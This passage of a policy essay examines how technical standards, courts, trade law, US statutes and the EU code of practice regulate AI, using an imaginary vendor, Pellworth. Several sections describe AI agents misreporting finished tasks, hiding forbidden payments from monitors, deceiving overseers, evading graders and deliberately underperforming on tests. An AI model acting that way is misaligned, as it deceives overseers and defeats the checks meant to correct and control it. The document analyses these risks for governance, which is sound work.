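The presumption ends if the Commission withdraws the standard's reference from the Official Journal, and an authority can rebut it with evidence. It does not cover other laws, such as those on data protection. Even when a system complies with the Act, Article 82 lets authorities demand action if the system still presents a risk. The presumption has little practical effect for now, because the EU has postponed the duties for systems like the hiring agent until December 2027.

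### Two judgments on harmonised standards

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after crushed stone under a Dublin youth centre swelled and cracked the building. A harmonised standard covered the stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard. The Court held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. Private bodies had written the text, but the Commission had requested and supervised the work, and publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal gave the standard legal effects.

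The Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract. If a hospital sues Pellworth because the agent rejected the best applicants, a perfect record under EN 18286 will not settle whether Pellworth broke its contract.

The judgment matters for any future clause on alignment. Suppose a cited standard required Pellworth to prevent an agent from "evading" oversight. If Pellworth and the authority disagreed about whether the invoice agent's hidden payments counted as evasion, the Court of Justice could make the final ruling on what the clause meant, even if the committee had left it vague to reach consensus.

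The second case concerned free access to these texts. Standards bodies sell their documents. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German notice for the draft on human oversight, lists a price of at least €105.20. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public had an overriding interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that affects them.

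M/613 acknowledges that the new AI standards may be subject to such requests. A nurse whom the agent rejected could therefore ask the Commission for EN 18286 and check what Pellworth was supposed to do. She would still not see Pellworth's risk assessment, which the standard does not require Pellworth to publish.

### The rest of the European set

EN 18286 requires a company to comply with the essential requirements, and other standards are meant to explain how. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, still listed the main ones as under development in July. SIST's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the enquiry-stage dates for risk management, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* for logging, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* for cybersecurity, and ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a Serbian notice, for accuracy and robustness.

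| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026; cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft; enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | 10 | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft; enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
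| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft published August 2026; German comments closed 7 October |
| Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Draft; Serbian comments closed 6 January 2026, before the renumbering |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft; enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft in July 2026 |

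The standards depend on each other. For example, the data standard relies on the bias standard for part of Article 10. A company that wants the presumption for a whole product will need most of the standards, and if one is late, the company has to supply its own evidence for the requirements that standard would have covered.

### Systems that may have learned to evade oversight

An alignment concern is most likely to enter European law through the standard on human oversight. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 covered human oversight together with logging and transparency. JTC 21 has since split that draft, and human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3.

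Nannini and colleagues, working from the January 2026 drafts, describe two situations that any standard on Article 14 would have to address. In one, a language model has learned from text containing many examples of people, organisations or AI systems avoiding oversight, and may reproduce that behaviour. In the other, developers have trained the model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for getting round human or automated graders. Either way, the system might evade oversight even when its instructions clearly forbid this. The paper concludes that companies need constraints outside the model as well as instructions to it.

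This comes close to stating an alignment problem in the language of compliance, but it is not a quotation from the draft. The unpublished texts were confidential, and Nannini and colleagues say they worked out from the Act what a standard would need to contain. They may still have stayed close to the draft. They name three forms of oversight (reviewing actions afterwards, intervening as they happen, and monitoring continuously), and the August draft has almost the same three categories.

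That draft's table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has no heading on evasion. Its headings include reaction times, overloaded overseers and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily). Four others list things an overseer should be able to do: disregard, override or reverse an output, or move the system to a safe state. Most of these headings suit a system that makes mistakes and a person who might miss them. Evasion would fit best under the heading on identifying risk scenarios.

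M/613 gives the drafters a reason to include the risk that an agent might evade oversight, because the request covers risks that arise from a system's design and development, and the developer's choice of rewards is part of both. But drafters must also follow the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice, not necessarily including experimental research. Most tests for evasion are still experimental. The committee could therefore require Pellworth to consider whether its agent might evade oversight, but not specify how to test for it.

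Pellworth would have trouble answering that question, because it bought its model and does not know what the training rewarded. The AI Act requires model developers to give companies like Pellworth technical documentation, but a developer may not know either. It would be safest to assume that the model might evade oversight and to limit what it can do. According to Nannini and colleagues, the cybersecurity draft gives the example of an email assistant that needs to read messages but does not need to send or delete them. Pellworth could likewise let its agent rank applicants but allow only a human recruiter to reject them.

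Such a limit is less useful when oversight depends on what the agent reports. Nannini and colleagues cite experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. A standard could require an independent record of which applications the hiring agent opened, which would be more useful than a general ban on evasion.

### Trade rules

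An international standard can also gain force through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments that regulate products to use relevant international standards as a basis, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A similar requirement to use international standards applies to the bodies that write voluntary standards.

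Peru used the agreement against the EU in a dispute over sardines. An EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. An international food standard let sellers of other species use the name with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU because the EU had not based its regulation on the international standard and Peru had shown that the standard would have served the EU's aims.

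A country that exports AI could make the same argument about ISO/IEC 42001. The EU would probably reply that a standard which lets companies set their own risk criteria is inappropriate for protecting fundamental rights, which seems a stronger argument than the one it made about sardines. A government that set a pass mark for accepting shutdown would be even less exposed to such a challenge, because no international standard sets one for it to contradict. It would still have to avoid restricting trade more than necessary.

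The agreement may not cover much of the AI industry. It applies to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, which falls under other rules. Enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body stopped functioning at the end of 2019, so a government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing.

### American safe harbours and SB 53

Some American states offer a legal defence, known as a safe harbour, to companies that follow a recognised framework. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that suffers a data breach can defend itself against certain claims by showing that its cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a listed framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

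States have extended the idea to AI. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

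These laws give companies a reason to look for their own faults. But NIST wrote its AI framework as voluntary guidance, with suggested outcomes and no "shall" clauses, so a judge has to decide what it means to comply substantially with a document that sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but Pellworth could meet them by setting itself lenient criteria and then rely on that compliance in court.

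California's SB 53 gives standards legal force by holding companies to their own promises. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards. They do not have to adopt any particular standard, but they must follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can therefore violate the law by breaking a commitment to a specific clause of a standard, but it promises very little if it says only that its approach is "informed" by one, as OpenAI does.

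SB 53 also addresses alignment more directly than any published standard. Developers have to report certain safety incidents to the state, including a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception must be reported only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This reporting duty doesn't require a pass rate, so legislators could write it without solving the measurement problem, but it does depend on the developer noticing the deception.

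### Contracts and liability

A buyer can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. A hospital might consider only suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though public buyers in the EU that specify a standard generally have to accept equivalent solutions. In the United States, a 1995 law directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, including in purchasing.

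The hospital could require Pellworth to hold weekly stop drills on the invoice agent and report the results, even though no standard contains such a clause. Pellworth would probably accept this to win the sale. But Pellworth would have much less success imposing similar terms on the developer of the model inside the agent, because it is one small customer among thousands.

Courts can also give weight to a standard after a product causes harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If an injured person shows that a product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that met the requirements gets no presumption that its product was sound. The company can escape liability if obeying a legal requirement caused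 the defect, but following a voluntary standard would not normally count.

American courts have long taken a similar view of common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather reports and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because radios were cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI company that followed every published standard could lose in court if its agent deceived an overseer and an inexpensive independent log would have revealed the deception.

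## Committees, consensus and delay

EN 18286 is so far the only standard that gives companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission originally wanted it and the accompanying standards by 30 April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC did not adopt it until July 2026. JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, writes by consensus, so it had to find wording that hundreds of people with different employers and aims could accept.

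### Inside a working group

To take part in JTC 21, an engineer at Pellworth, the imaginary seller of AI agents, must first join the AI committee of her national standards body, which can then appoint her as an expert to one of JTC 21's working groups. In Sweden that committee is SIS/TK 421. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) told colleagues at Lund University that any employee could take part, because the university's AI network had supported membership of the committee.

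The experts' employers usually pay them, because CEN and CENELEC do not. A large AI company can easily afford this, and its employee learns early what the rules are likely to be. A small charity has to take the time from other work. White and Larsson list this opportunity cost among the reasons few civil society groups take part, and they think academics should participate much more.

The EU partly funds the standards work of four organisations that represent groups with less money. According to the European Commission, the average annual grants are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). These grants cover their work on all standards, not just those on AI.

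Members of a working group comment on a draft using a form that asks for the clause, the problem and their preferred wording. An editor proposes an answer to each comment, and the group discusses the disputed ones until nobody sustains an objection. If a draft drew 1,000 comments and the group spent five minutes on each, it would need 83 hours, or more than 40 two-hour calls. The revised text could then attract new comments.

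Vague wording is often the quickest way to reach consensus. Suppose a draft requires an AI agent to stop within five seconds of an instruction. A consumer group wants two seconds. A company whose agents update large databases wants a minute, because stopping halfway could corrupt the records. After three meetings, someone suggests "within a time appropriate to the intended purpose", and everyone accepts because each can interpret it to mean their own figure.

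The drafting rules forbid such subjective wording, so the group might instead write that the provider "shall define and document" the time. An auditor could then check only that the provider has written down a number. The group could also change "shall" to "should", or move the sentence to an annex that contains no requirements.

The Commission found signs of this problem in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's draft harmonised standards. One of their main concerns was how detailed the technical requirements were. Under their checklist, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, others should be able to reproduce the tests, and the requirements should apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet that last criterion, because Article 17 of the AI Act is itself about how the company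 works.

### Commercial stakes and delay

The best-known evidence on why consensus can take so long comes from *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012), which examines the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) from 1993 to 2003. The IETF writes many of the internet's technical standards. Over that decade the internet changed from a research network into a commercial one, and the time the IETF needed to agree on a standard more than doubled.

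Companies' growing interest could have caused the delays, but the technology was also becoming more complicated and the engineers busier. To separate these causes, Simcoe compared IETF documents that become official standards with those published for information or as experiments. Engineers write both in much the same way, but companies have less reason to fight over a document that the IETF does not endorse as a standard.

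Simcoe measured commercial involvement by the share of messages on a group's mailing list that came from company addresses (the "suit-to-beard ratio"). Groups with a higher share took longer to agree on standards, but not on their other documents. Complexity or workload alone should have slowed both, so Simcoe concludes that conflict over who would profit from the chosen design explains part of the delay.

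The IETF mostly writes compatibility standards, where every company gains something from agreeing. In JTC 21, companies also disagree about how much safety they should have to pay for, and the committee includes trade unions and consumer groups that may object on principle. Simcoe's result suggests that such a committee would be slow even if everyone in it worked hard and in good faith.

### JTC 21's missed deadlines

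CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission made its first request before the Act was final, so the drafters were working from a legal text that could still change. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a target of August 2025.

Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes JTC 21 in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in European standardisation has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Smith also mentions heated disputes over working methods and who may take part. In another post, Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies, the number of interests involved and the lack of established practice in some areas the Commission wanted to standardise.

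Other European standards have been late too. The revision of the main cement standard has taken more than a decade, and Smith suggests that AI may be harder to standardise than cement. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products.

The lack of established practice matters most for alignment, because more staff or a shorter comment period would not give the committee a reliable test of whether an agent evades oversight.

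### The decision to skip the final vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the two organisations' committees, tried to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives a new target of the end of 2026 and describes two main changes.

First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. Second, if a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication and deal with comments from the enquiry in that version.

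ISO and IEC also let a committee skip the final vote, but only when the draft needs no technical changes after the enquiry. The European measure would let a draft skip it even if the enquiry had turned up something to change. Suppose the Danish standards body noticed during the enquiry that the draft on human oversight ignored agents that evade their overseers. Normally, it would submit a comment and see how the committee answered before casting its final vote. Under the European measure, it would have to vote against the whole draft or wait for the next version. If the Commission cited the first version, companies could meanwhile rely on a standard with a known gap.

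Within a week, leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, as MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports. They objected to leaving the drafts to handpicked experts. They were in charge of writing standards themselves, so they presumably understood the time pressure.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* adds that the boards acted under pressure from the Commission and gave the work to a less accountable group. It reports that many critics wanted to pause the work until it was clear how the European standards would fit with those of SC 42, the international AI committee. Supporters considered the shortcut necessary to match the duties in the AI Act.

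CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that anyone could still comment during the enquiry. This defence is stronger for the drafting group than for the skipped vote. A few people usually write a clearer text than a few hundred, and the others can still correct it. But inviting comments is less useful if they cannot change the version about to be published.

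The shortcut did not keep the work on schedule. By early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC had still published only one of the main standards, EN 18286.

### How late standards changed the law

Five weeks after the boards' decision, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) made the start of these duties depend on the Commission confirming that standards or other support were available, and set a final date when the duties would apply regardless. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

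As a result, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

| High-risk systems | First date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as Pellworth's agent for ranking job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

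The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun. Companies that had prepared for August had therefore spent months not knowing whether the law would apply to them.

The delay also means more systems may never have to comply. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If Pellworth starts selling its hiring agent to private hospitals in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the duties begin without meeting the high-risk requirements. Many AI products change too often for the exemption to last, but it gives companies a reason not to update old designs.

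Before the postponement, companies had good reason to want the standards finished, because without them they would have to prove compliance in their own way. The new regulation showed that late standards could also give companies more time to comply. Nobody has shown that companies delayed the work to gain that time, and with fixed dates they have less reason to try, unless they expect legislators to move the dates again. In February 2026 the Commission said it could fall back on issuing guidance to fill the gaps, though it did not then plan to write common specifications.

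### Who sits in JTC 21

JTC 21 does not publish its experts' affiliations, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the participants itself and found 143. Kroet (2025) writes in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that 55 per cent of them came from companies or consultancies. Academics made up 16 per cent and civil society 9 per cent. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors.

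The Commission cites a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness began in March 2025. The survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that only participants and some officials can open.

The two counts may not be far apart. Fifty-five per cent of 143 is about 79 people, which leaves 64. If eight self-employed consultants moved from the first group to the second, the second would become the majority. A consultant may be an independent specialist or may be working for a large AI company, and outsiders cannot tell which without a list of clients. Both counts may also be incomplete. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only the people it could identify in a committee with hundreds of experts, and the survey relied on people filling in a questionnaire.

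The number of people involved is also a poor guide to who shapes the text. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the most important subjects. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. Neither count measures how much time people spend on the work, and an employee who can spend two days a week rewriting clauses will probably have more influence than someone who attends one meeting a month.

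The confidentiality rules make influence hard to trace. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes are not to reveal who said it or whom that person works for. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), whose purpose is to widen participation, refers readers to their national standards bodies for details of the drafts.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

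In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's authority, so the complaint was about how the Commission supervises them. The group relied on the court rulings that treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that the public should therefore be able to see who wrote them and how.

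The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that it was much more involved in this work than usual, but had also said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. In its full reply in February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21.

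It rejected most of the specific requests.

| Request | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | It does not have them; the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert |
| Make consultants declare their interests and clients | The conflict rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that build AI |
| Publish minutes and working documents | Drafts are not law, and publication would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests |
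| Balance the interests represented | It funds civil society groups, and companies need a central role because they have the expertise and will use the standards |

The answer on consultants is the least convincing. A ban on conflicts of interest would indeed remove much of the committee, but members could instead be required to disclose their conflicts and continue drafting. An engineer would name her employer, and a consultant his clients.

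The Commission has a better legal argument on working documents, because the Court of Justice ordered the release of standards the EU had already cited but did not decide whether the public could see the minutes of the meetings that produced them. Anjinho acknowledged this in April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, but still thought the question mattered because the standards could affect fundamental rights.

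Anjinho closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

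The Commission can fairly say that it did its job, but the Ombudsman's decision does not endorse the secrecy. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow the suggestions, which came six weeks after the citation of EN 18286 but early enough to affect most of the other standards.

### Technical knowledge and choices about rights

Excluding companies from a committee would probably produce a worse standard, because they know things the committee needs. Someone who has never run an AI agent might write a stop test that every model passes, or one that no working product could meet. Companies also have to apply the finished standard, so they are likely to notice when two clauses contradict each other.

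Knowing how to build a hiring agent does not tell an engineer how many qualified nurses it should be allowed to reject wrongly, or whether mothers may bear more of the errors than other applicants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) points out that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights. Earlier laws used them for matters such as machine safety and chemicals in toys. Those standards also involved value choices, since a safer toy costs more, but hardly anyone disputed that toys should not poison children.

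The Commission's review only partly solves this problem. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of one that meets the legal requirements. Where the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, many standards could pass. The committee can then choose a level in private or leave it to each company, so no elected body makes the choice.

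Legislators could set such limits themselves and ask the committee to write only the tests. The EU does this for car exhausts, where the law sets the permitted amount of each pollutant. The approach would suit the hiring agent, because people can debate an acceptable error rate without knowing how the model works.

It would help less with a requirement that an agent accept shutdown, because the difficult choices are in designing the test. Many of the people able to design that test work for the developers whose models would have to pass it, or depend on those developers for access. Publishing their affiliations would let outsiders see whether the test's writers had also trained the models, though it would not make the writers neutral.

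## Rules for the most capable models

Written rules about loss of control, deception and dangerous capabilities already exist for developers of the most capable AI models, but no standards committee wrote them. Nine experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the most detailed set, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies wrote most of the others themselves.

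Speed is one reason. Work on the code began in September 2024 and the Commission published it about ten months later, in July 2025, while ISO/IEC 42001 took forty months. The experts consulted companies, governments and civil society, but could settle disputes by choosing the wording themselves.

The other reason is that the code and the Commission's request for harmonised standards treat "state of the art" differently. The code defines it as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, whereas the request calls only for accepted good practice. A developer that signs the code may therefore have to use experimental tests for evasion that a harmonised standard could leave out.

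### The EU's code of practice

The safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, currently those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
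- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

No published ISO or IEC standard addresses loss of control as directly as the code does. The code lists causes of this risk, such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. It also directs developers to consider whether a model can recognise that it is being evaluated.

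For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Suppose the developer of the model in Pellworth's invoice agent has signed the code. The developer instructs the model to hide a forbidden payment from a monitor and counts how often the model succeeds.

| Tier | Payments hidden successfully | Condition for going ahead |
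|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | 5% to 50% | A separate log that the model cannot alter |
| 3 | Over 50% | No release |

The model succeeds 12 per cent of the time, which puts it in tier 2. The code also requires a safety margin, partly because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. The developer might therefore treat 40 per cent as if it were 50.

The developer chose all these numbers. A rival could put the top line at 80 per cent and still satisfy the code if it justified that choice. The code also lets developers express risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". ISO/IEC 42001 similarly lets Pellworth set its own acceptable rate of wrong payments, but the code adds stricter conditions. The developer must fix its tiers in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this stops the developer from relaxing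 them when a release is due. The developer must also send its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

Basing tiers on capabilities also avoids part of the measurement problem. Testing whether a model can hide a payment when told to is easier than testing whether it would do so unasked. Developers may add a model's tendencies to their tiers but do not have to. The approach works well while models are too weak to evade a monitor. Once a model can evade one, its safety depends on the safeguards around it or on the model not trying, and the code has no agreed test for whether it will try. The capability test could also fail if a model deliberately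 did badly on it.

The code calls for evidence that test results predict behaviour outside the test, which developers can supply by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from real use. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

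### Legal effect of the code

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission (2025) says they can rely on the safety and security chapter to comply with these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only that chapter.

A company that signs the code gets less protection than one that follows a harmonised standard. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the underlying duties.

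The AI Act treats the code as a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission's current standardisation request, M/613, covers high-risk systems, and the Commission does not appear to have requested a standard for general-purpose models. The code lets signatories rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, but no published standard covers how to set a risk tier for loss of control.

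Some of the code also needs explaining before anyone could turn it into "shall" clauses. For example, one commitment requires developers to say who is responsible for managing risk. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret that commitment. The report separates four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and provides a detailed checklist for allocating them. A standards committee could easily adapt the checklist, because it concerns the organisation and not the model.

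### Company frameworks and OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers have two kinds of private specification. A safety framework states which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. A model specification describes how the company wants its model to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is the best-known example. The code requires every signatory to give the AI Office such a document, covering the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions and what it should refuse.

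| | EU code | Company safety framework | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Managing systemic risk | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Intended behaviour |
| Author | Experts appointed by the Commission | The developer | OpenAI |
| Who sets the limits | The developer | The developer | OpenAI |
| Who can change it | The Commission's process | The developer | OpenAI |

In Khlaaf's terms, the Model Spec is mostly a system requirement because it states what its makers want. A safety framework is closer to a safety requirement because it starts from potential harms. Neither is a standard, but a committee could use parts of both if their terms were stable, outsiders could check them, and rival companies agreed on them.

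The terms are not stable yet. In the frameworks of 2025, OpenAI's "High" described a level of capability, while Anthropic's "ASL-3" described a set of safeguards, so a buyer could not directly compare models by these labels. Companies also change which risks their frameworks cover. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways. Three months later, the EU code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four risks.

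The Model Spec has become less like a technical standard. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) reorganised it in October around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and retired much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This is sensible for a model that will face situations nobody foresaw, but it makes compliance harder to check. A laboratory can easily test whether a model obeys a rule never to reveal a password, but testing whether it shows "care", another of the five values, is harder, and two laboratories might mark the same answer differently.

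The frameworks are easier for outsiders to check, at least for their procedures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and some evaluators now work inside the companies. But showing that a company has followed its framework perfectly doesn't show that the framework's limits are safe. The code has the same weakness with model specifications. It requires developers to disclose how they intend a model to behave, but sets no minimum for how closely the model must match that intended behavior.

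Agreement among rivals is the hardest to get. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is understandable, but if every company had one, the least careful company could loosen the rules for all. Six American companies did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, date to 29 September 2026. The signatories agreed to establish standards and best practices, according to Altman, but they still had to decide what to measure.

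### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November OpenAI suggested an answer. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

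A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Testers look at the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the text is "pay the supplier today", and the model gave those four words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the loss is ln 256 / 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect prediction would have a perplexity of 1.

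OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman included the measure in a broader proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI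 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

The proposal is attractive to a standards committee because, unlike most ideas in AI safety, its measure has an exact formula, and anyone with the model and the text can repeat the calculation. The committee would still have to agree on the text and on how to divide it into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,200 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 288. The first splits the passage into 300 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.96. The second splits it into 360, so its loss per token is 0.80 and it looks much stronger. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.24 for both.

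Choosing the text is harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on private code and their figures are therefore not on the same scale. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble one set of texts for all developers. The third party would have to keep the texts secret, since a model that had trained on them would predict them unusually well.

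### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it would make a poor basis for a limit.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which can make the model much more capable without changing the loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists examples using Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

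| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
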